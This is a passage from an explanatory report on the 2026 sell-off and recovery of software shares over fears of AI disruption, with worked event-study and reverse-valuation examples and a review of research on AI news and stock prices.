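The $830 billion includes losses from before the plug-ins came out. The six sessions also appear to include the day Microsoft's shares fell after it reported results. If so, that fall accounts for about 43% of the total, and it happened before Anthropic released anything for lawyers. Headlines that attribute the whole trillion dollars to a legal plug-in therefore overstate its effect, however much of the rest it caused.

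The $2 trillion figure best measures the larger decline because it counts losses from the peak in October 2025. The index was about 25% below that peak in mid-February, so its members must have been worth about $8 trillion at the peak.

### Loans and private credit

The fall in software shares soon spread to the shares of companies that lend to software firms. Many of these lenders are private credit managers, which raise money from investors and lend it directly to businesses. Reuters reported that on 3 February shares in Blue Owl Capital fell 9.8%, Ares Management 10.2% and KKR 9.7%. Private equity firms, which buy whole companies and often borrow heavily to do so, had also favoured software.

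Loan prices fell as well. Ford and Reinicke reported that within four weeks, more than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies had dropped to distressed levels, meaning prices low enough to suggest serious doubt about repayment. The losses on those loans were smaller than that total.

Unlike a shareholder, a lender whose loan falls due in five years has little reason to care about damage expected after ten, unless the borrower will need a new loan to repay the old one. Some investors in loans to software companies may therefore have feared trouble within a few years. They may also have demanded a higher return for holding anything connected with software, or sold because they needed cash.

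The managers may have been less exposed to software than their share prices suggested. Blue Owl told investors that software made up 8% of the assets it managed, but on 5 February its shares were heading for an eleventh straight daily loss. An asset manager earns its income from fees, so its shareholders also had to consider whether worried clients would take their money elsewhere.

### The April low and the recovery

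By April people were calling the fall the "SaaSpocalypse". Ehsan reports that the software fund IGV rose 41.46% between 13 April and 12 October, when it was 5.34% higher than at the start of the year, so on 13 April it must have been about 26% lower than at the start of the year. Ehsan's comparison fund, which tracks the S&P 500, gained 13.41% over the same six months, so a general rise in share prices explains only part of the rebound.

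Jose writes that the sector began to recover in late June. In early July an index of chip makers lost 12% in two sessions as investors moved money from chips to software (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*). The S&P 500 software and services index then had its best quarter since the spring of 2020, and on 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025.

The rise since April mostly made up for earlier losses. Investors who bought IGV in April had made a large gain by 12 October, but the fund was still 0.68% lower than it had been a year before.

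Reporters and analysts gave several explanations for the recovery. Jose credited strong earnings at Salesforce, ServiceNow and Accenture, as well as partnerships between software companies and AI laboratories. Security companies had done especially well because customers were spending heavily to protect themselves. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial said that AI had helped many software companies more than it had disrupted them. Ehsan said that companies prefer to buy AI inside programs they already use, because their data, permissions and records are there. Ehsan also said that an established vendor can add AI to an existing contract, while a newcomer has to win a contract first.

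Earnings forecasts improved, but by much less than share prices. At the end of March, analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow 13.8% in 2026. By early October, according to the LSEG data that Jose cites, they expected 20.6%. That change raises expected 2026 earnings by about 6% (1.206 / 1.138 ≈ 1.06), while IGV rose by 41%. The fund and LSEG's sector do not contain exactly the same companies, but most of the rise must have come from investors paying more for each dollar of expected 2026 earnings.

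Ehsan reached the same conclusion, arguing that software profits rarely accelerate so quickly, and warned that one season of weak company guidance could reverse the gain. But better prospects after 2026 or a lower discount rate could justify a higher price for the same near-term earnings.

Some of the optimism was about timing. Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir told Reuters that the SaaSpocalypse had not happened nearly as fast as some on Wall Street had expected. Disruption that comes later than investors had feared makes software companies worth more today, even if the eventual damage is just as large. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thought the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a greater threat to traditional software firms.

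### Software in the chip sell-off of November

In November investors again sold AI-related shares, this time mainly those of chip makers. *Software Shares Survive the AI Decline* (Herbert, 2026), a Financial Times article of 26 November, reported that software had escaped the worst of the fall. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, had dropped more than 20% from its recent peak. State Street, a bank that holds shares for large institutions, found that its clients had sharply cut their holdings of chip makers in the preceding weeks and bought more software shares. Max Uleer of Deutsche Bank compared the mood about chips to the mood about software six to nine months earlier.

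Software shares held up better than chip shares but still fell. Herbert reported that the S&P 500's software and semiconductor groups were both slightly below their levels at the start of the year, with software a little ahead. On 6 October, the software and services index had been up 5% for the year. Herbert's software group may exclude service companies such as Accenture, but if the group and the index are similar, software shares fell at least 5% in seven weeks, erasing their gain for the year.

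On 17 November, IGV traded at its lowest level in more than three months (National Business Daily, *US Software Shares Fall, Salesforce Down 5.7%*, 2026). It closed 3.29% lower that day (Baystreet.ca, *What Software Stocks Like CRM, INTU, and NOW Plunged*). Salesforce fell 9.45% as it faced reports of layoffs and questions about a cyberattack (Silverman, *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*).

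Returns also varied widely around the average. By 26 November the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72% and 89% since the start of the year, and Microsoft had recovered from its earlier losses. But Salesforce and Adobe were both down more than 30%, and Intuit was down 58%. Several of the companies at the centre of the February fears had made little or no recovery. The S&P 500 gives larger companies more weight, so gains at a few of them can lift a sector's index while many of its members remain far below their old prices.

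Lawrence Jamieson of Barclays said investors had stopped seeing the whole software sector as threatened and had begun separating lasting winners from the rest. He also said software companies were still selling few new shares, which suggested that confidence had not fully returned (Cailianshe (2026), in *The AI Wind Has Changed for US Stocks*). Kristina Hooper of Man Group was more sceptical, calling 2026 a guessing game in which investors had judged software hastily before shifting their worries to chips.

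The split grew wider in December. On 2 December Salesforce reported a strong quarter but gave a cautious forecast, and its shares fell sharply (Wheatley, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, 2026). Soon after trading began the next morning, Salesforce was down 11% and ServiceNow 5.5%, while five security companies were up between 10.6% and 13.5% (24/7 Wall St., *Cybersecurity stocks surge at the open while Salesforce drops 11%*, 2026).

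Security companies also had good news of their own that day, when Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and five other technology companies backed US government advice to adopt, as soon as possible, encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Yardeni (2026) reported in *US SECTORS CALL* that investors expected customers to have to upgrade their security, and that funds holding shares in security companies reached record highs. The S&P 500 ended that week flat, but its technology sector lost 1.3%, and its semiconductor index was 21.5% below its average over the previous 200 trading days.

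### Anthropic becomes a public company

Until 19 November, investors who expected AI to replace established software could sell the incumbents' shares but could not buy Anthropic's on a stock exchange. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The shares closed their first day 17% higher, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

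Anthropic's shares were down 14% early on their second day of trading, close to the offer price again (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads*). On 25 November they closed higher while shares in companies that supply AI infrastructure fell (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). Fortune reported that by 4 December Anthropic's shares were about 45% above the offer price.

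Researchers can now use Anthropic's daily share price to study fears of disruption. If investors expect the company to take customers from software vendors, news of a better Claude model should raise Anthropic's share price and lower theirs. If they expect vendors to profit by building Claude into their products, both should rise. Anthropic's shares had traded for only 11 days by 4 December, in an unusually turbulent market, so it is too early to tell which pattern is more common.

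## Whether AI news moved the prices

Much of the evidence that AI news drove down software shares is that the shares fell within days of Anthropic releasing a product. But shares move every day for many reasons, and reporters tend to attribute large moves to the most striking news available. If the 2026 fall had other causes, it doesn't show that investors expected disruption. Economists test such claims with event studies, which compare how far shares moved around a piece of news with how far they would normally have moved.

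### How an event study works

The researcher first picks the day on which investors learned the news. Using returns from before that day, often about 100 trading days of them, the researcher estimates how each share usually moves with a benchmark, such as the stock market as a whole. This gives a predicted return for each day around the event. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the prediction:

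$$AR_{it}=R_{it}-(\alpha_i+\beta_iR_{mt}),\qquad CAR_i=\sum_{t=\tau_1}^{\tau_2}AR_{it}$$

*R*ᵢₜ is the return of share *i* on day *t*, and *R*ₘₜ is the benchmark's return. *α*ᵢ is the share's usual daily return when the benchmark does not move, and *β*ᵢ is the percentage the share usually moves when the benchmark moves 1%. The cumulative abnormal return, *CAR*ᵢ, is the sum of the abnormal returns from day *τ*₁ to day *τ*₂.

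Suppose an AI company announces a tool that reads contracts, and a vendor of contract software has an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.2% | −6.2% | −5.0% |
| Day after | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.1% | −0.5% |
| **Sum** | −1.0% | −1.2% | −7.7% | **−6.5%** |

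The vendor's daily returns add up to −7.7%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 points of that, which leaves a cumulative abnormal return of −6.5%. The researcher then compares firms that the news should affect with firms that it should not. If three similar vendors have cumulative abnormal returns of −2%, −4% and −9.5%, the four vendors average −5.5%. If four firms in unrelated businesses average −0.5%, the gap between the two groups is five percentage points.

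A gap of that size could still be due to chance. Suppose each share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% a day. If the eight firms moved independently, the gap would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap of five points. But shares in one industry tend to move together. If the correlation between firms in the same group is 0.5, the standard error rises to 3.9 points, and a gap of five would not be unusual. Data on eight software firms from one bad day therefore provide much less evidence than data from eight separate events.

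### What an event study can miss

An event study measures only the surprise in the news. Suppose investors think there is a 60% chance that a coming AI tool will work well enough to cut a firm's value by 30%. Before the launch, they mark the shares down from $100 to $82. If the tool works, the shares fall to $70, and the event study shows a loss of about 15%, about half of the full 30%. If it fails, the shares rise back to $100, even though the firm's business has not improved.

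The choice of date can decide the result. Anthropic released its plug-ins for Cowork on Friday 30 January 2026, but *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) dates the legal plug-in to 2 February. A three-day window centred on 30 January runs from Thursday to Monday. It includes Thursday 29 January, when software shares were already falling after poor results, but leaves out Tuesday 3 February, when legal publishers' shares crashed. A window centred on 2 February includes the crash.

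Other news can also fall inside the window. Neuberger Berman's *Software Leads AI-Driven Tech Rout* (2026) lists weak US jobs data among that week's worries. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), gold and silver prices had collapsed just before that week, with silver losing about 30% in a day as investors who had borrowed to buy it had to sell. Some of those investors may have sold software shares to raise cash.

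Even a clean result cannot show whether investors expected lower cash flows or applied a higher discount rate, because either can produce the same abnormal return.

### Labour costs and the release of ChatGPT

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023), the best-known event study of generative AI, found that the technology raised the value of many firms. The paper scored how far AI could do the tasks in each occupation, then used each firm's mix of occupations to work out its workforce's exposure. A portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed firms and sold short the least exposed earned 5% in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A later version (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) put the gain at 0.44% a day, or about the same over ten trading days.

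The gain could have come from AI making workers more productive or from AI replacing them. To distinguish the two, the researchers separated core tasks from supplemental ones. A talk published by the Atlanta Fed (2026) describes core tasks as the daily work that makes an employee valuable to the employer, so an AI system that can do them is more likely to replace the employee. After ChatGPT came out, changes in exposed firms' hiring and profits were more consistent with replacement than with higher productivity. Share price gains were larger at firms with more data of their own.

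This result is consistent with the later fall in software shares, because Eisfeldt and colleagues measured how much of a firm's work AI could do, whereas investors in 2026 worried about how much of its product AI could replace. A software company can score high on both, since its programmers and its customers can use the same coding agent. The researchers found that the effect of labour exposure was distinct from that of product exposure, and some industries lost value after ChatGPT's release.

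### Share prices around 29 model releases

A single release may coincide with unrelated news, but this is much less of a problem when researchers average over many releases. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, collected 29 releases by five leading AI developers between early 2024 and early 2026. They measured exposure without judging what any firm does. Using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models, they built a weekly index of growth in AI use from the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of active users. For each share they then estimated

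$$r_{it}=\alpha_i+\beta_i^{AI}\,AI_t+\beta_i^{m}\,r_{mt}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

over the previous 13 weeks. *AI*ₜ is the index of growth in AI use, *r*ᵢₜ and *r*ₘₜ are the returns of the share and the market above the risk-free interest rate, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the part of the share's return that the equation leaves unexplained. A firm has a high AI exposure, *β*ᴬᴵ, if its shares tend to do well in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast.

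The fifth of firms with the highest exposure outperformed the fifth with the lowest by 1.7% from a leading developer's release to five days later. After the researchers adjusted for other known influences on returns, the gap was 0.9% and only marginally significant. The gap had begun to open in the five days before the release, which suggests that some investors anticipated it. The 36 releases by other developers had weaker effects. These results are decent evidence that AI news moves share prices, though the typical effect is small compared with the falls of February 2026.

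Borri and colleagues found that high-exposure firms beat low-exposure firms by an average of 60.4 basis points a week over the whole sample (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). That compounds to about 37% a year before trading costs. The gap still averaged 34.3 basis points a week when they left out the weeks with a release by a leading developer, so the overall figure doesn't measure a reaction to releases alone.

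Such a large and lasting gap has at least two possible explanations. Investors may have demanded a higher return for holding shares that depend on AI's progress, or AI may have kept beating expectations for two years, so that shares in the companies likely to benefit kept rising. Only the second would mean investors were revising their beliefs about AI, and 108 weeks of data are not enough to distinguish between the two.

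The study also shows little about software as a sector. High-technology firms had an average exposure close to zero, while retailers had the highest. The high-technology average could combine software firms that gain from AI with others that lose. AppLovin, which makes software for advertisers, had the highest exposure of any company in the S&P 500, and the chip maker AMD was among the lowest. Yet AppLovin lost almost a fifth of its value in one day during the February selling. Each estimate of exposure uses only 13 weekly returns, so the ranking of individual firms may be partly noise. A company's shares could also rise when people use more AI and fall when a new AI product threatens the company.

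Exposures of this kind seem to contain information about what firms will do. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise for AI agents alone. Firms with higher exposure were later more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings. After Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025, job postings at a firm one standard deviation above the average in exposure grew by 4.73 percentage points less over six months than at a firm with average exposure. There was no such difference before the release. This supports the idea that investors had some sense of which firms agents would change, though the effect concerns hiring, not lost customers.

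### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese model releases show how much the timing of a market reaction can vary. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares returns around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 with those around Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| Share or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
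|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between the 24th and the 27th, after people had tried the model and outside analysts had written about it. An event study with a three-day window around the release would have found almost no price reaction. Investors reacted to Kimi K3 almost at once, perhaps because they had learned from R1 to take Chinese releases seriously.

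The two releases coincided with nearly equal falls in the broad indices, but the share prices of individual companies suggest that investors saw them as different news. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its o1-preview model. If good AI could be that cheap to run, the world might need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one trading day. Kimi K3 cost $15, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gave investors no comparable reason to expect lower demand for chips. It was mainly bad news for other Chinese laboratories that sold similar models. Shares in Alibaba, which also develops AI models but has many other businesses, hardly fell.

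These figures are raw returns, with no predicted return subtracted, and Taboga does not treat them as estimates of what the releases caused. Companies were publishing results in both windows, and in July 2026 investors were also selling chip shares for other reasons while the US–Iran war escalated again. The window for R1 is also based on market commentary about when prices moved, which makes a large reaction more likely to appear. The pattern across firms is more convincing than the totals, because a war would not obviously hurt Zhipu AI seven times as much as Nvidia.

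### Anthropic's announcements in early 2026

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) applied the method to Anthropic's announcements about updating old software. Many banks and insurers still depend on programs written in COBOL, a language from around 1960. If AI agents can rewrite these programs cheaply, the consultants who maintain them should lose business and the banks should save money. Gong compared eight vendors, such as IBM and Accenture, with 16 financial companies that use old systems. The table shows their average abnormal returns from the day before each announcement to the day after.

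| Event in 2026 | Vendors | Financial users |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic webinar on coding services | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: reports that Anthropic's COBOL claims had hit IBM | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The February result fits the theory for the vendors. About 5.5 points of their 6.4-point fall came on 23 February, the day before Gong's event date, when CNBC covered the news. IBM had its steepest one-day drop since 2000, and one very large fall can move the average of a group of eight substantially. Under the theory, the financial users should have gained, but they also fell.

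Gong's benchmark makes the study unsuitable for measuring the fall in software shares. The predicted returns come from seven control firms, among them Microsoft, Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit, so the average abnormal return of those firms is zero by construction. If news about AI had cut all software shares by 10%, this method would not have shown it. The control firms were probably affected too, since abnormal trading volume in their shares in late February was almost as high as in the vendors' shares. A recovery in software shares would also make the banks appear to fall, which may explain their puzzling loss in March.

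Gong also counted terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe" in each company's filings. Shares of companies that used them more did not clearly fall further. Being a vendor mattered more, with an estimated extra loss of 2.6 points, but that estimate was just under two standard errors from zero. Gong calls the exercise exploratory, and 31 firms and three dates are too few to support firmer conclusions.

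*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Green, Li and Papanikolaou, 2026) deals more directly with the fall in software shares. It reports that firms whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse than others around the launch of the Cowork plug-ins, as we would expect if investors feared AI. However, many of these firms are also highly valued growth companies, which investors were already selling for other reasons.

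### Other reasons for software shares to fall

Each rival explanation of the fall predicts that a different set of shares should have suffered most.

| Explanation | Shares that should fall most | Other expected signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Firms whose products resemble what new AI tools do, in any country | Falls soon after AI news |
| Slowing growth | Firms with weakening sales, whether or not AI could replace their products | Lower forecasts for the next year or two |
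| Missed forecasts | Firms that have just reported poor results | Falls on the days of those reports |
| Higher interest rates | All firms whose profits lie far in the future | Rising bond yields |
| High starting valuations | The most expensive shares in every industry | Smaller falls in cheap software shares |
| Forced selling | Whatever indebted or nervous funds own | Recovery within days or weeks |

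Interest rates are the easiest to rule out. BIS reported that long-term US bond yields showed no clear trend in the months before March 2026. Higher rates can lower software share prices. The example firm, worth $1,972 million at a discount rate of 10%, would be worth about 24% less at 12%. Baker Boyer's *Software Stocks, AI Disruption, and the Importance of Diversification* (2026) attributes a fall of nearly 40% in software shares in 2022 to the Federal Reserve's rapid rate increases.

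Missed forecasts explain part of the fall, above all Microsoft's one-day loss in late January. They do not explain the fall in the rest of the sector, because most software companies were reporting earnings above analysts' estimates, according to Robeco's *Software rethought* (2026). The investor Tunguz (2026) compares the fall with an earlier crash that was caused by forecasts. On 5 February 2016, LinkedIn lost 43% after forecasting growth of 20–22% when analysts expected 30%, and Tableau lost 49% as its licence revenue growth slowed sharply. Most of the fall came in a single session, and the selling reversed within weeks.

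The evidence on slowing growth is harder to interpret. Tunguz found that revenue growth predicted software companies' returns in 2026 better than profit margins or size did. Shares in companies growing faster than 20% a year were up, while shares in slower-growing companies were down. Adobe and Salesforce, for example, were growing by less than 10%. Goelzer's *Software Companies May Have to Rewrite Their Future* (2026) adds that growth in the number of seats had begun to slow as customers hired fewer people. Software firms might therefore have lost value even without AI. But AI may also most threaten the firms that are growing slowly, and customers may be hiring less because of AI, so both explanations predict much the same pattern.

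Earnings forecasts for different years help to separate fear of AI from an ordinary slowdown, which should first show up in forecasts for the next year or two. Arrieta (2026), in *A Bug in the Software*, reported that estimates of longer-term earnings growth had started to decline while the near-term outlook was stable or improving. This is the pattern we would expect if fear of AI had driven share prices down. It is not independent evidence, though, since analysts may have cut their long-term estimates because the shares had fallen.

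High starting valuations probably played a larger part. Deutsche Bank argued in February that investors were correcting expectations that had perhaps been too optimistic, Fortune (2026) reported. Investors were also selling shares outside software. By MSCI's measures, US shares with fast growth, high profitability and favourable analyst forecasts began to lose ground to other shares in late 2025, before Anthropic launched Cowork, and by February their losses exceeded those of the dot-com crash. Investors were moving into banks, energy and industrial companies.

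High valuations may have made the software sector vulnerable, but they do not seem to explain which companies' shares investors sold. If they did, the most expensive shares should have fallen most. Fast-growing companies usually have the highest valuations, and in Tunguz's data their shares did best. Shares in Palantir, which had revenue growth of 47%, were among those that had risen.

Some investors sold in a hurry. Robeco described people "just wanting to get out", and Troy Rohrbaugh of JPMorgan called some of the selling not completely rational in Bloomberg's *JPMorgan’s Rohrbaugh Says Stock Market’s in ‘Sell First’ Mode* (2026). Hasty selling differs from forced selling, in which a fund needs cash and sells whatever it can. Listed funds that lend to private companies offer a partial test of whether the selling was forced. According to BIS, shares of the funds with many loans to software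 firms did about five percentage points worse than shares of those with few, so investors were choosing what to sell partly by its connection to software. Prices pushed down by forced selling also tend to recover once it stops, but software shares kept falling until April.

The strongest evidence that fear of AI lowered share prices is the pattern of losses on 3 February, just after Anthropic released its legal tool, when Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom fell several times as much as the software index. Neither interest rates nor high software valuations would explain why companies that sell legal information and documents fell so much more than the index. In discussing the worst returns among US sectors from 3 to 5 February, FTSE Russell (2026) suggested that AI could also disrupt financial data analysis and tax planning, because the skills involved are structured and sometimes formulaic. Over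 the whole winter, BIS found that the volatility of individual shares rose much more than that of the market index, which is consistent with investors changing their minds more about particular companies than about the economy.

The fall on 3 February was only a small part of the decline. With the software index set to 100 at its October peak, it lost about three points that day and 37 in total by April. AI news very probably caused most of the three-point loss, but much of the rest came on days without such a clear trigger. Investors may have been slowly working out the implications of AI agents, as they did over a few days with DeepSeek R1, but they were also moving away from expensive growth shares over the same months. The 37% fall therefore overstates how much investors expected AI to cost these companies.

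## What expectation a given price implies

Even when fear of AI clearly caused a share price to fall, the size of the fall does not show how much damage investors expected, or when. Analysts use reverse valuation to work back from the price to a market-implied expectation. The arithmetic is simple, but many different expectations usually fit the same price.

### Three readings of a 25% fall

At the original price of $1,972 million, the example firm's first ten years of cash accounted for $838 million and everything after year 10 for $1,134 million. Suppose the price falls by 25%, to $1,479 million. If investors still expect the same cash until year 10 and still require a return of 10%, the later years must now be worth only $641 million. Undoing ten years of discounting turns this into a terminal value of about $1,662 million as of year 10. Rearranging the constant-growth formula gives the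 growth rate that would justify the price:

$$g=\frac{r\,TV_{10}-CF_{10}}{TV_{10}+CF_{10}}=\frac{0.10\times1{,}662-199.9}{1{,}662+199.9}\approx-1.8\%$$

Investors used to expect cash flow to grow 3% a year after year 10, and now they expect it to shrink 1.8% a year. But two quite different changes in expectations would produce the same price. Values in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Reading | What investors now believe | Years 1–10 | After year 10 | Total |
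|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | Cash shrinks 1.8% a year after year 10 | 838 | 641 | 1,479 |
| Higher discount rate | Cash is as before, but the required return is 12.1% | 758 | 721 | 1,479 |
| Risk of collapse | There is a 43% chance of no cash after year 10 | 838 | 641 | 1,479 |

The 43% is the lost $493 million divided by the $1,134 million at stake. This calculation assumes investors saw no such risk before the fall.

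Changing both the required return and expected growth can produce the same value. If investors require an 11% return and expect growth of 0.6% after year 10, the firm is again worth $1,479 million. It is also worth about that much if they expect the firm to perform as planned for 23 years and then close.

The same price is therefore consistent with several beliefs, and those in the table have very different implications for AI. Investors who expect a slow decline think the firm will gradually lose customers or pricing power. Those who see a 43% risk of collapse still think the firm will probably be fine. Those who require a 12.1% return may expect no extra damage and just want more compensation for uncertainty.

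The shares' later returns would hardly help show whether the discount rate had risen. If it had, shareholders should earn an average of 12.1% a year from now on instead of 10%. But a single share's yearly return might have a standard deviation of 30%, in which case it would take about 800 years of returns for the 2.1-point gap to reach two standard errors.

Reverse valuation is better at ruling out exaggerated claims. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (2026), an essay last updated in March, argued that software shares were priced for an extinction that companies' results did not remotely support. By then, the software fund IGV had fallen 32% from its peak the previous September. For the example firm, a 32% fall would imply either that cash shrinks by about 4.6% a year after year 10 or that there is a 56% chance it stops then. Either would be a serious loss, but investors would still be paying about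 two-thirds of the old price. Good results in 2026 would not contradict either belief, because both concern what happens after year 10.

### Evidence that can narrow the choice

Another possible explanation is that investors expected damage soon, which can be checked against analysts' earnings forecasts. The example firm would also lose 25% of its value if growth in the first ten years dropped from 8% a year to about 3.5%. Cash flow would then be 8% below the old forecast by year 3 and 16% below it by year 5. Analysts who expected this would be cutting their estimates, but in 2026 they were raising them for software. This is evidence for the explanations in which the damage comes late or the discount rate rises, although investors may have been more pessimistic than analysts.

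Option prices could help to separate a slow decline from a risk of collapse. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. For example, an option might allow its owner to sell the whole example firm for $1,000 million a year from now. If investors learn within the year that the firm has no future after year 10, its value will drop to about $838 million and the option will pay $162 million. If the chance of that is 43%, the option pays about $70 million on average. If everyone already expects a slow decline, the firm is worth $1,479 million and the option is nearly worthless, because it would pay only after some unrelated disaster.

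Option prices can be used to estimate the probability of a collapse only if news of it arrives before the options expire. The price of a one-year option would not reflect a collapse that nobody can foresee until year 8. Investors also pay extra for insurance against bad times, so the calculated probability tends to be too high.

Credit spreads, the extra interest a company pays compared with a government, contain information about the nearer future. If lenders lose half their money when a borrower defaults, two extra percentage points of interest a year compensate them for an additional 4% yearly chance of default. Lenders may also be charging more for the same risk, which is the discount-rate problem again. Where a company has issued both five-year and 20-year bonds, comparing their spreads would be more useful, because a spread that widened mainly on the longer bonds would suggest that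 lenders feared the distant years.

Short interest is less helpful, because short sellers profit equally from a slow decline, a higher discount rate or a panic. Some of those behind the doubling of borrowed software shares by January 2026 may not have had a strong opinion about software. Cailianshe's *US Software Stocks Face Their Own Earnings Test* (2026) described a popular trade in which investors bought chip shares, as the main winners from AI spending, and sold software shares short. That trade makes money whenever chip shares do better than software shares, even if both rise.

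Offers to buy whole companies are a different kind of evidence, because a bidder usually studies the business closely and risks a lot of money. In August there were reports that the private equity firm Silver Lake was negotiating to buy Workday, which sells personnel and accounting software. Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities told Cailianshe that such interest suggested investors did not expect the worst scenarios of disruption. But nobody had confirmed the talks. A buyer who plans to cut costs can also pay more than the market price while sharing other investors' fears about AI.

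Differences between firms are the most useful evidence for 2026. A higher discount rate for the whole sector should lower share prices roughly in proportion to how distant each firm's cash flows are, whatever its products do. It cannot easily explain why Intuit fell 58% between the start of the year and late November while Palo Alto Networks rose 89%. For the example firm, a 58% fall would require a discount rate above 18%, or near certainty that its cash flows will stop after year 10. Intuit's cash flows differ from the example firm's, but a fall that large is hard to explain without a much worse forecast of its profits. A higher discount rate could still plausibly explain a fall of 15% or 20%.

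### Forecasts and multiples in 2026

A share price equals expected earnings per share multiplied by the price–earnings ratio, or multiple, which is what investors pay for each dollar of those earnings. Any change in price therefore splits into two parts:

$$\frac{P_1}{P_0}=\frac{E_1}{E_0}\times\frac{(P/E)_1}{(P/E)_0}$$

*P* is the share price and *E* is what analysts expect the company to earn per share, usually over the next 12 months. The multiple, *P*/*E*, reflects everything else that affects the price, including growth in later years and the discount rate.

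During the February fall, expected earnings rose while prices dropped, so the multiple must have fallen by more than the price. In the recovery between the end of June and early October, the median share price of 49 software companies rose 45%, the median multiple 32% and median expected earnings only 8% (CFi.CN, 2026, *AI Drives a Recovery in Software Valuations*). By these figures, the multiple accounted for nearly four-fifths of the rise.

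A 32% increase in the multiple is almost exactly what the example firm would need to recover from a 25% fall. In the earlier table, that would require investors to raise their forecast of growth after year 10 from −1.8% to about 3%, lower their required return from 12.1% to about 10%, or drop the 43% chance they had given to a collapse. Investors made a change of about this size in little more than three months. Faster expected growth between the second and tenth years could also have contributed.

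Much of the change came within a few weeks. On 23 July the S&P 500's software and services sector was down 22% for the year, and by late August it had risen 24% in a month, according to Cailianshe. The 13 software firms in the S&P 500 that had reported results by then beat earnings forecasts by an average of 10%, and only one missed revenue forecasts. Microsoft reported its fastest cloud growth in four years, and its shares had their best day since October 2008.

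If investors feared damage in the 2030s, it's odd that one quarter's results changed so many minds, because results for the spring of 2026 contain very little information about cash flows after 2036. They would matter more to investors who had expected AI to start hurting sales within a year or two and now expected the damage later. Or perhaps the good results made investors less nervous, and they accepted a lower return. George Webb of Morgan Stanley wrote that the risk of disruption had not gone away, but that resilient earnings and a wider choice of AI models had improved the outlook for the sector.

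By 8 October the S&P 500 software and services index had a price-to-earnings multiple of 25.4, close to its ten-year average of 26.3. Investors were paying about as much for a dollar of software earnings as they had before coding agents became a worry. Share price gains varied widely by type of company, however. The median rise was 58% for security companies, 51% for makers of infrastructure software such as databases, 40% for makers of general business applications, and 36% for makers of software that serves a single industry. Security and infrastructure companies had also reported faster revenue growth and profit margins six or seven percentage points higher, which explains part of their larger gains.

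### Productivity gains inferred from share prices

Economists have also tried to infer from share prices how productive investors expect AI to make programmers. According to Borri and colleagues, *The macroeconomic effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab, 2026) measures the implied productivity gains in software engineering from the exposure of firms' share returns to an index of AI shares.

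A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose a bank and a retailer both employ programmers to write software for their own use. The present value of the programmers' future pay equals 40% of the bank's market value and 10% of the retailer's. When the AI index rises by 10%, and after subtracting the effect of the wider market, the bank's shares tend to rise by 1.1% and the retailer's by 0.5%. If the only relevant difference between them is how much they spend on programming, then

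$$\text{expected fall in programming costs}=\frac{1.1\%-0.5\%}{0.40-0.10}=2\%$$

for each 10% rise in the index. If AI news doubled the index, the same relationship would imply that programming costs fall by 20%. Doing the same work for 80% of the cost means 25% more output per dollar, so 25% would be the market-implied productivity gain. With many firms, a regression would replace the comparison of two.

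Such a calculation needs strong assumptions, including that firms keep the savings. If competition forces the bank to pass half of the savings on to customers, its shares rise less and the calculation captures only part of the true gain. Software vendors are a worse problem, because they spend heavily on programmers but their shares may fall on good news about AI. Including them could make the implied productivity gain look small or negative even when investors expect it to be large.

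The AI index is also an imperfect measure of news about AI's progress at programming. It can rise because chips are scarce, because investors have become less cautious, or because AI is getting better at something other than writing code. A researcher has to decide how much of the index's total rise came from AI news, and the final estimate is proportional to that amount. The estimate leaves out gains that investors already expected before the data begin.

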